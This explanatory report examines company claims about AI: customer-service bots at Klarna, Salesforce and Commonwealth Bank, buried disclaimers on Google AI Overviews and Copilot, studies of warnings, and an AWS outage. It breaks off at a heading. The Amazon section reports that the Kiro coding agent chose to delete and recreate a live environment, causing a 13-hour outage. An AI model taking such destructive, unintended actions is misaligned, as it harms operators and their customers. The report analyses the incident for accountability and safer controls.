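In February 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that people do. In May he told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised the work, and that the result was "lower quality". Some journalists reported this as a reversal, including Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. A Klarna spokesperson replied that the company was "very much still AI-first".

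Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong, and he had a reasonable argument about the size of the change. Klarna had two of the new freelance agents when it announced the scheme. It was not replacing employees who left and was giving the bot more work. He admitted he tended to predict that things would happen in three months when they would probably take three years.

It is harder to tell whether quality fell. Klarna wrote in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after it introduced the bot. Both this and the admission could be true if most customers were slightly happier and a few were much less happy. For example, if nine customers in ten rated the service 0.1 points higher than before and the tenth rated it 0.9 points lower, the average would not change.

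It is also possible that he meant the human service. He told interviewers that outsourced agents had known little about the product and followed rigid templates, and the recruits were meant to replace them. On that reading, Klarna had spent too little on people, and the bot was not the problem. But this also weakens the February 2024 claim that the bot was "on par with human agents", because the chief executive later called the human service poor. He also conceded that Klarna had not been especially good at automated phone menus and FAQs, so some of the bot's success may have come from answering questions that a better help page would have prevented.

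The promise he made alongside the admission, that a customer who wants a human will always get one, was already in the 2024 release.

### Savings, and the stock market listing

By November 2025 Klarna said its bot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication on customer service, and Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) both reported these figures without giving the period the savings covered. If the $60 million was the total since launch, including $40 million in 2024, the bot saved only $20 million in most of 2025, a slower rate for supposedly more work. If the $60 million was a yearly rate, savings had risen by half.

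Klarna's accounts don't directly support either figure. The company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. Active customers rose 32% over the same period, so the cost per customer fell by about a tenth. A useful bot could explain that fall, but so could fixed costs being spread over more customers.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs were already dropping quickly before the bot launched. They were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to the newsletter Fintech Takes, which went through the prospectus Klarna filed before selling shares to the public. They fell by $47 million in the year before the launch and $37 million in the year after. Klarna had already started using AI to help its staff settle disputes between shoppers and merchants, which may account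 for some of the first fall. The number of customers was also growing, so costs might have risen in 2024 without the bot. Nobody outside Klarna can tell how much of the second fall is due to the bot.

According to Fintech Takes, a large part of Klarna's pitch to investors was its lower operating costs, which it attributed mainly to AI. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that the period of aggressive automation "sort of matched" the preparations for the listing, and she wondered how much of the claimed saving was for show. She offered no internal evidence for this suspicion about motive. Her complaint that customers had received generic answers and could not get help with complicated questions is easier to check.

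Siemiatkowski also became more confident about what had happened to the agents. In the 2024 interview he said that nobody had lost their job, "as far as I know, at least". According to CX Dive, he told a podcast in February 2026 that the agents had simply moved to other work and that "nobody lost their job". The agents worked for contractors, so Klarna had no obvious way of knowing, and neither account mentions any attempt to find out.

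### Klarna in late 2026

Klarna now describes AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". Some of its human agents are customers who log in and answer questions for extra money, which Siemiatkowski compares to driving for Uber. He has said that satisfaction with these agents is "through the roof", without giving a figure.

In June, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026), drawing on a Guardian report, wrote that the bot still handled most basic questions while a growing number of these gig workers took the complex ones. Gig workers typically get no paid leave or health insurance from the company. Klarna has therefore corrected its dependence on the bot while keeping labour cheap, although Siemiatkowski still says there was too much focus on cost.

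Klarna's own workforce also continues to shrink. In February 2026 the company credited AI for higher productivity and reported that headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022. That period began more than a year before the bot launched. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, down from about 3,000.

The results Klarna (2026) published in November show 122 million active customers and quarterly revenue of $1 billion, up 12%. The financial highlights contain no figure for the bot. The next day, Klarna announced a new assistant that can shop, book restaurants and draft emails for customers, with a waiting list and a small group of early users. Klarna wrote in *From returns to restaurant bookings* that this assistant keeps customers "firmly in control". Its one concrete example is that customers approve email replies before they go out.

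### Salesforce: two messages about reliability

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. It also sells a system of AI agents called Agentforce and uses AI agents for its own support, so it is both a developer and a deployer. When it replaces its own staff with AI, it also shows buyers what they could do.

In 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". He said AI was handling about half of customer conversations and the quality of service had not changed, according to Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*. Salesforce gave fewer figures than Klarna, and the two companies' figures are hard to reconcile. Salesforce's AI took about half of the conversations and its support staff fell by 44%, while Klarna's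 bot took two-thirds of the chats and, if 700 means full-time jobs, replaced 23% of the agents. Either Salesforce's AI was handling much more demanding conversations than Klarna's, or Salesforce cut more jobs than the AI's share of the work would justify. Benioff called the change a "rebalance", which may mean that some staff moved to other jobs.

Benioff compared the handover from AI to people with a self-driving Tesla that asks the driver to take over when it can't tell what is happening. This works when the system detects a problem. A system that hallucinates doesn't detect one, so it doesn't hand over. To know whether quality had held up, a customer would need the rate of wrong answers in the conversations that the AI didn't hand over.

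Salesforce had already acknowledged this problem in *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* (May 2025), writing that language models perform so inconsistently that business leaders find them unreliable. The company tested AI agents in CRMArena, its simulated workplace, on the tasks of service staff, analysts and managers. Even with guidance in their instructions, the agents called the right software functions less than 65% of the time. Salesforce took this as evidence that they were not ready for use in large companies.

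According to the same article, Agentforce includes what Salesforce calls a Trust Layer, "ensuring every interaction is safe, consistent, and reliable". The layer scans messages for abusive content, hides personal data and ties answers to the company's own records. Only the last of these affects whether an answer is correct, and a model can still misread a record. Salesforce had measured how unreliable agents were in a test, but it gave no figure for how reliable Agentforce was with the Trust Layer switched on.

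Salesforce's evidence from real use came from one customer, the accounting firm 1-800Accountant, which reported that Agentforce resolved 70% of its chats in tax season without an appointment, a case or a call. As with Klarna's repeat inquiries, a client who gave up would also have ended the chat without any of these, and Salesforce did not explain how it distinguished resolved chats from abandoned ones.

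Salesforce executives later began telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Information's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* contrasted this with a year of Benioff promoting the product as a way to save money using such models. The usual alternative is ordinary software with fixed rules. If a refund always requires an identity check, a programmer can write that step into the software so that it happens every time, whereas a model that has only been told to make the check may skip it.

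The new sales message is closer to what Salesforce's researchers had measured. In a May 2025 article, the company presented the inconsistency of language models as a problem that the rest of its platform was solving. Its later advice amounts to using the model for fewer things. That advice also benefits Salesforce, which has always sold rule-based software and can now sell it together with language models. The May article came before the executives' remarks, so it isn't a response to them. Buyers deciding where to use Agentforce would want to know how much more reliable it becomes when it uses the model less, but Salesforce did not publish figures on this.

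Salesforce had known since at least May 2025 that AI agents failed more than a third of the time in its own test, and it replaced thousands of support staff that year. The decision may have been reasonable, because the test is harder than ordinary support, where many questions are simple. The satisfaction data behind Benioff's assurance would help show whether it was reasonable.

### Commonwealth Bank: what the staff knew

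Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller claim than Klarna and had to abandon it within weeks. At the end of July 2025, the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new bot that took simple requests had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It said staff would be free to concentrate on matters "that need empathy and experience".

The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* quotes the union as saying its members had seen calls increasing, the bank offering overtime to cope, and team leaders answering phones themselves. Members called the bank's claim "an outright lie". A few weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised to the 45 workers.

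The staff's account shows that the bank had left out the total amount of work, which the decision depended on. Its figure of 2,000 covered only the calls the bot deflected each week. If other causes add 3,000 calls a week over the same period, the bank needs more people. The union's evidence therefore did not strictly prove the 2,000 wrong, since both sides' numbers could have been right if the bank was estimating how many calls it would have received without the bot. But a bank that is paying overtime to answer phones has no spare staff, even if the bot is deflecting 2,000 calls a week.

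Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it was doubtful support for cutting 45 jobs. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls is about 44 each, or one every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. If a call and the notes afterwards take 10 minutes, 2,000 calls are the work of about nine people. The 45 may have had other duties or unusually long calls, but the bank's announcement, as ITPro reports it, didn't address either possibility.

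Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, helped test the bot's answers before losing her job in the cuts. "Inadvertently, I was training a chatbot that took my job," she said. She chose not to return. The bank later signed a multi-year partnership with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, promised to keep investing in staff and their AI skills.

Commonwealth Bank's correction was the fastest of the three because its own employees knew how long the queues were and could take the matter to their union and a tribunal. Klarna's agents worked for contractors, which had other clients and little reason to challenge a customer in public. Outsiders who doubted Klarna's numbers had to rely on a 15-minute trial, interviews and, a year later, a prospectus.

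### How often companies rehire

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank attracted attention because they were early and well known. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) also lists the carmaker Ford among the companies rehiring people after AI fell short of their expectations. Surveys give a rough idea of how common such cuts and regrets are.

Customer service departments seem to have cut fewer jobs because of AI than the publicity suggests. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service and support leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Most said staffing was steady while they served more customers.

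Gartner also predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people to do similar work. This is a forecast, not a count of rehirings, and Gartner advises companies on such decisions. If it came true for the companies in Gartner's survey, about one service department in ten would have cut staff and then rehired.

ITPro cites a survey in which a third of UK technology leaders said they had cut staff in favour of AI and later regretted it. Of those who had made cuts, 55% said they had acted too hastily.

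Companies give mixed reasons for rehiring. In a Canadian survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, 38% of employers said that AI had needed more human oversight and quality control than they expected, and 38% said that demand for their business had grown. The first group misjudged AI, but a company that rehires because it is growing may have been right about the technology. In the same survey, 35% said that productivity gains had fallen short, and 35% had run into risks or compliance problems once no person was doing the job.

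The reason for the original cut is often just as uncertain. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, said that wider economic conditions, and not automation alone, had influenced most of the recent job cuts. A company that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway looks modern to investors, and it may later rehire because business has improved, even if its AI worked well. Gartner expects many of the returning jobs to have different titles, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell that a company has changed its mind.

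## Google and Microsoft: warnings placed where few users see them

A disclaimer about AI errors helps only the users who see it in time. Google put its health warning behind a button, and Microsoft put its bluntest warning in its terms of use. These warnings still look more candid than the statements from Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, which told the public how well their AI was doing.

### Google's AI Overviews and health questions

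AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above the ordinary search results. Users get them without asking and can't turn them off, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Soon after the US launch in 2024, Google had to remove answers that told people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, as Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* describes.

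Google has said that, on more serious subjects, its summaries let people know "when it's important to seek out expert advice" and when to check what they have read. This is a claim about what the product does, so anyone can test it by searching.

In January 2026 a Guardian investigation into health searches reported that one overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because the disease makes it hard to keep weight on, and patients who eat too little may become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery.

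Another error concerned liver blood tests. Google's overviews gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Experts said the ranges could differ drastically from what doctors consider normal. A seriously ill person might conclude that nothing was wrong and skip the follow-up appointment.

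Google removed the overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. It said that it does not comment on individual removals, and that its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. Google therefore never told patients who had read the deleted ranges whether those ranges were wrong.

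The removal was also narrow at first. Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced an overview, and Google said it was reviewing them, according to The Independent. Several hours after the Guardian's report, none of the variations that Storyboard18 describes showed an overview, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removals but warned that other wordings could still bring up a misleading answer. People phrase a medical question in many ways, so deleting answers one search at a time corrects only the errors that a journalist or charity happens to find.

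### A health warning below "Show more"

The Guardian examined the health warnings on Google's AI Overviews in February. Its story, reprinted by the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that no disclaimer appeared when users were first shown medical advice. Users who clicked "Show more" got additional advice, with the warning below all of it in smaller, lighter type. Google wrote there that the text was for information only, that people should consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that "AI responses may include mistakes."

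Fewer people remain at each step on the way to such a warning. As a made-up example, suppose a fifth of users click the button, half of those get to the end, and half of those read the small type. Then one user in 20 sees the warning, and most of the others leave with only the advice.

Google did not deny that the warning was missing from the first view or that the type was smaller and lighter. It argued that the overviews themselves "frequently mention seeking medical attention", where appropriate. This defence has merit, because a sentence in the middle of an answer telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance probably helps more than any footer.

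The AI itself writes the advice to see a doctor, so the advice appears only when the system generates it. An answer that confidently gives the wrong normal range for a liver test isn't especially likely to include it. To support its claim, Google could have asked doctors to mark the wrong answers in a sample of health searches, then counted how many of those answers advised the reader to see a doctor before any click. Google said "frequently" but gave no count.

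The experts the Guardian consulted mostly wanted the warning moved. Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, asked for it at the top and in the same size of type as the rest. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust. He added that the AI's errors are only part of the problem, since users may leave out important context or misjudge their own symptoms. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, blamed the design, which she said favours speed over accuracy. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford, said that a single summary at the top of the page feels like a complete answer and discourages people from reading further. If she is right, the format also makes users less likely to reach the warning.

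Google has removed overviews for some medical searches but not others, and it has given AI a larger role in search. In May 2026 it added a box at the bottom of every overview that lets users ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, according to Common Sense Media. The Guardian had found the health warning in the same place in February.

### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's Copilot AI assistants answer questions, write text and carry out tasks. The company's website promotes Copilot as "AI built to help you get things done". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, has said he uses it in his daily work.

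In the spring of 2026, Reddit users noticed that Microsoft's terms of use for Copilot, which took effect on 24 October 2025, included the bolded sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also wrote that Copilot can make mistakes, that users should not rely on it for important advice, and that they use it at their own risk.

In the same revision, Microsoft added rules for shopping through Copilot and for "Actions", tasks that Copilot carries out on the user's behalf. Users are "solely responsible" for the results of Actions. Microsoft was therefore calling Copilot entertainment in the same document that set rules for using it to shop and carry out tasks.

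Some of the criticism went too far, because the terms did not cover every Copilot product. They applied to the consumer apps and websites, and to conversations with the consumer assistant through other companies' apps. They excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into office programs such as Word and Excel, unless a particular app stated otherwise. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that business customers have separate contracts. The Next Web (2026) set the entertainment clause beside the news that fewer than one in 30 eligible users pays for Copilot. That comparison is shaky if the paying users are mainly office customers, because the clause generally did not apply to them.

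Individuals had more reason to be confused. The document was titled "Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use", and Office Watch found that only the web link and a mention of a "personal AI" showed which customers it was for.

Microsoft told Windows Latest that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and that the next update would change it (*Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose*, 2026).

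The history of the wording supports most of this. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says You Should Take Copilot Seriously but Not Literally* traced the entertainment sentence through archived versions of the terms. In the older versions, the sentences that followed it already told users not to rely on the service:

| Version | Purpose of the service | Warning about errors | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
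| February 2023 until October 2025 | "for entertainment purposes" | Not error-free; may generate incorrect information | Don't rely on it or use it for advice of any kind; use it at your own risk |
| From 24 October 2025 | "for entertainment purposes only" | Can make mistakes; may not work as intended | Don't rely on it for important advice; use it at your own risk |

The reference to entertainment and the warning against relying on the service were both old, but Microsoft reworded them in October 2025, when it was already building Copilot into most of its software. It added "only" to the reference to entertainment and narrowed the warning from advice of any kind to "important advice". Microsoft said it had rewritten the terms to be "clearer and simpler", and someone turning legal prose into plain English could easily have made the wording blunter without intending to change its meaning.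 Even so, someone edited the wording that autumn, so it had not simply survived unnoticed from the Bing days.

The warning gave Microsoft legal cover whether or not anyone read it. The separate Microsoft Services Agreement, which also applies to Copilot, limits what a customer can recover to one month's fees, or $10 if the service is free, according to passages quoted in *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, from ConductAtlas' automated record of companies' terms.

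The entertainment clause is an odd ungrounded claim because it overstated the product's limits. Microsoft itself said the clause did not reflect how people use Copilot. Users could learn no more about how often Copilot is wrong from the clause than from the advertising.

### Copilot's terms since April

The October 2025 text appears to be the latest version of the Copilot terms. If so, Microsoft has not yet made the change it promised in April. However, it has updated related documents, including its Services Agreement. In the version that took effect on 30 September, Microsoft (2026) renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers.

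Microsoft's clearest statement of how it now wants individuals to see Copilot is a "transparency note" of 18 August. In it, Microsoft (2026) says that Copilot helps people "move from idea to finished work" and lists uses including research, shopping, editing files and sending emails. In a fairly frank section on limitations, Microsoft says that Copilot can invent plausible facts and misrepresent even good sources, works best in English, and is no replacement for professional help. Microsoft asks people to review everything before acting on it.

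The note is vaguer about how well Copilot performs. Microsoft argues that accuracy is too narrow a measure for an assistant, because two people may disagree about whether an answer is useful. It takes performance to mean that "the application performs as users expect". This makes some sense for a poem or a birthday message, but whether two drugs are safe to take together does not depend on the user's preferences. The definition also means that an assistant that makes mistakes would still count as performing well if its users expected them.

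It has also become harder to tell which rules apply. In August Microsoft began to merge its consumer and office Copilot apps, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026) reported. People can now switch between work and personal accounts in one app. Their data stays separate, and the background colour shows which account is active, but Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) warns that users can now more easily paste company material into a personal chat by mistake. A user who picks the wrong account may also ask a work question under the consumer terms.

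Microsoft (2025) told administrators that, in response to customer feedback, they could put the Copilot Chat disclaimer in bold and link it to their own AI policy. The default remained ordinary type, so employees see the bold version only if their administrator turns it on.

### What other developers put in their terms

Other developers also warn users in their terms, but they don't call their products entertainment. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Anthropic warns that answers from its assistant, Claude, "may not always be accurate". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks users not to rely on its output "as the sole source of truth" or as professional advice. OpenAI uses nearly the same wording as xAI, and its users also accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk", as quoted by TechRound, a British business site. Several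 states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

Microsoft's rule is stricter than OpenAI's, and it conflicts more sharply with how the company advertises Copilot. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax rule and then checks the tax authority's website is doing what OpenAI's terms require, but under Microsoft's wording, the same person should not have relied on Copilot for anything important.

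None of these warnings identifies which answers are likely to be wrong. They apply equally to a correctly named capital city and an invented drug dose. They are also weak evidence that a company is responsible, since any developer can write them.

### Experiments on disclaimers

The notice users are most likely to see is a short line in the product itself, such as "AI can make mistakes". Researchers have tested whether notices like this change what people do.

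Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, showed 594 online participants a mock-up of a chatbot. They warned some participants beforehand that it might give faulty information, and they varied whether its style was authoritative. The warning had no detectable effect on trust. The authoritative style raised trust, and participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more persuaded by it. A developer that adds a disclaimer but keeps the confident tone may therefore have changed very little.

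Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured behaviour more directly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They asked 400 people either to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test or to estimate quantities from pictures. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again, so the researchers could tell whether the advice made their answers better or worse. One version of the advice came with a disclaimer, another highlighted the uncertain parts, and a third left the answer implicit, so participants had to work it out.

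These changes reduced overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. But they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires following the model when it is right. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. If a notice makes people doubt every answer a little more, they avoid some errors but also reject some good answers.

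More specific expressions of doubt seem to work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began an answer with "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. The improvement seemed to come from following fewer wrong answers, although participants still followed some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Since the two phrases mean almost the same thing, this suggests that small changes in wording can affect whether people notice a warning.

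### When a general warning makes people less accurate

A general notice can make people less accurate. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *h* the chance that a person would be right without it, and *r* the share of the AI's answers that the person follows. The person is then right with probability *ra* + (1 − *r*)*h*. If a notice lowers *r* by *d* for right and wrong answers alike, this probability changes by *d*(*h* − *a*), so the notice improves accuracy only if the person alone is more likely to be right than the AI.

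The table uses invented numbers for a person who would be right 60% of the time alone.

| | Person's accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Person's accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No notice, and the person follows 80% of answers | 52% | 84% |
| A general notice, and the person follows 70% of answers | 53% | 81% |
| A specific warning, and the person follows 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 64% | 86% |

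The general notice helps slightly with the weaker AI, but with the better one it lowers accuracy by three percentage points, because the person replaces some good answers with worse guesses. The specific warning helps with both. Real people won't behave this neatly, and questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for the person too, which reduces the benefit of ignoring the AI's answers.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for medicine. With the better AI, the general notice reduces how often people follow a wrong answer from 8% to 7% of questions, but increases how often they ignore the AI and guess wrongly from 8% to 12%. The notice is therefore worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a wrong guess. That could easily be true of the liver tests, where a person who ignores the overview would probably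 phone a doctor and a person who believes it might not.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers from chatbot answers

Chatbots used to put warnings in the answers themselves. Sharma, the Stanford researcher whom the Guardian consulted about Google, measured how quickly models stopped doing this in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), written with Alaa and Daneshjou. They put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They also showed 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, to models that can read pictures. They then searched the answers for disclaimers.

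In 2022, 26.3% of AI models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer. By 2025, 0.97% did. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, and most of the 2025 models gave no disclaimers.

The study counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it acknowledged in some way that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor was not enough, so the study doesn't show whether Google is right that its overviews often recommend medical attention. Some answers without a disclaimer may have included that recommendation, which is more useful. The researchers looked only at the answers, so a permanent disclaimer under the chat box would not have counted.

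The models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. This fits the idea that better models need fewer warnings, but developers may also have trained the newer ones to sound more fluent and less hesitant. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart. When MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI whether it had reduced medical disclaimers on purpose, the company declined to say and pointed to its terms of service.

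### The case for fewer warnings

There are good arguments for what the developers did. A chatbot that opens every reply about a headache by saying it is not a doctor wastes the reader's time, and people soon stop reading a warning that never changes. If a model is right far more often than its users, a warning that discourages them from following its advice can also do harm. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, varying only whether it was attributed to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, if they thought AI was involved.

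People do not seem to ignore all warnings, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. These warnings stop users until they make a decision, and the gap between the browsers suggests that design makes a large difference.

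In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people an AI helper and made some of them think before accepting its suggestions, for example by having them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. This reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. A developer that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a commercial reason to choose a less effective warning.

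Better answers also reduce the need for warnings less than the argument implies. A user who has had 50 good answers in a row is unlikely to check the next one, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. The companies don't show the same confidence in their contracts. OpenAI's models almost stopped telling patients that they were not doctors, but its terms still told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. The company could accept some responsibility for the answers if they are now good enough to do without the warning. Otherwise, the warning matters more for someone asking about a drug interaction than for the company's lawyers.

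Developers could warn less often and more precisely. For the liver tests, a useful warning would have been that normal ranges vary between laboratories and that patients should use the range printed on their own report. It would take about as much space as "AI responses may include mistakes" and could appear next to the number.

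## Amazon: an outage blamed on user error, not AI

Microsoft's terms make users responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf. Amazon similarly held its own engineers responsible for an outage in which one of its AI agents had a part.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, earns about 60% of Amazon's operating profit. It also sells Kiro, an AI coding tool that can carry out commands. In mid-December 2025, a system that AWS customers use to look up their costs failed for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make changes, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report republished by Ars Technica. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had concluded that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the system ran on.

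Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". In a blog post correcting the report on 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

### The size of the outage

Amazon's strongest argument is about scale. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a cost-tracking tool, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, which GeekWire reported was in mainland China. It did not affect computing, storage or databases. Rosner-Uddin's article had already included most of this, and noted that an unrelated AWS outage in October 2025 was far worse, taking ChatGPT and other services offline for 15 hours. But the headline went too far by suggesting that AWS as a whole had gone down.

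Amazon also called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration, and 13 hours is almost as long as the October outage. It said no customers had contacted it about the problem, which suggests the harm was small, although people who can't open a cost report may try again the next day rather than contact Amazon.

### Four things that went wrong

Amazon's explanation was that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, so Kiro could delete anything the engineer could.

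If the employees' account is right, the outage needed at least four things to go wrong:

| What went wrong | Would the outage have happened without it? |
|---|---|
| The engineer's role had too many permissions | No, if a narrower role had ruled out the deletion |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | No, if it had chosen a milder repair |
| Nobody stopped Kiro before it acted | No, if someone had read the command and refused it |
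| No second engineer had to approve the change | Probably not, if the second engineer had seen the plan |

Amazon calls the first of these the cause. There is a good practical reason to start there, because a role without permission to delete something can't be used to delete it, whereas nobody can guarantee that a language model will never try. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends controls outside the agent for this reason. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

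But the best thing to fix is not always the only cause. Amazon's argument explains why the deletion was possible. It doesn't explain why an agent asked to solve a problem would delete a live system. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The evidence for it therefore comes from anonymous sources, though Amazon corrected the article in some detail and would have had good reason to deny the deletion if it hadn't happened.

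Amazon had blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. With ordinary software, engineers can find and correct the faulty instruction. Kiro may have had no such fault, since deleting and rebuilding an environment is sometimes a sensible repair. This makes "AI error" hard to define, while a person with the wrong permissions is much easier to identify.

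### Kiro's request for approval

Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that by default Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action". But Kiro's *Autopilot*, updated in May 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, updated in August, explains that in this mode file edits take effect immediately, but commands still need approval unless the user has marked them as trusted. Deleting a cloud environment would normally take a command, so if the defaults were the same in December, Amazon's statement was too broad but probably right about the deletion.

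Users can turn these requests off. In Kiro's command-line version, one command lets every tool run without approval for the rest of the session, according to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*. The page advises users to keep approval on for AWS commands when working with live systems, "to prevent unintended changes".

So the engineer may have approved the deletion or turned off the approval request beforehand. Approving it would be user error in the ordinary sense, but turning off the request is a less clear case because Amazon offers that option. Amazon didn't say which happened. The role's permissions don't show it either, because they determine what a command can do once it runs, not whether a person sees it first. A senior AWS employee told Rosner-Uddin that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

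### Why the same permissions are riskier for an agent

AWS gives its customers a fuller account of the problem than Amazon gave the public. In an April 2026 security post, AWS told them they "must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". It explained that developers often hold broad permissions because they can be relied on to recognise a live system and think before deleting it. An agent with those permissions lacks that judgement and can make thousands of requests in seconds. In one of AWS's examples, an agent meant to clear out temporary files mistakes live data for temporary data and deletes it.

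Amazon was right that the same failure *could* happen with another tool or by hand, but that doesn't make it equally likely. An engineer might hold a badly configured role for years without using its most dangerous permission, and a conventional script deletes only what somebody wrote it to delete. An agent can delete something nobody had in mind, as a step towards some other goal. "User error" is a fair description of a role with too many permissions, but it omits a limit of the product, which is that Kiro can't be trusted to leave a permission unused.

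### Whether agents make more mistakes

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This claim is about how often mistakes happen, so it addresses the question more directly than "could happen" does. But there would be little evidence so far even if agents were much more dangerous than people.

Imagine that engineers cause one outage in every 10,000 changes to live systems, and that agents have made 5,000 changes. If agents are as safe as people, they should have caused half an outage on average. The chances of seeing exactly one or two are then:

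| Risk per change, compared with people | Exactly one outage | Exactly two outages |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 8% |
| Twice as high | 37% | 18% |
| Four times as high | 27% | 27% |

One outage is almost no evidence about which row is true. Two outages would favour the bottom row over the top one by more than three to one, which is suggestive but far from proof. Amazon could test this much better with its own records, because it writes up incidents in a process it calls Correction of Error. It would need to count how many changes agents and people had each made and how many went wrong, but it published neither number.

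### The second incident

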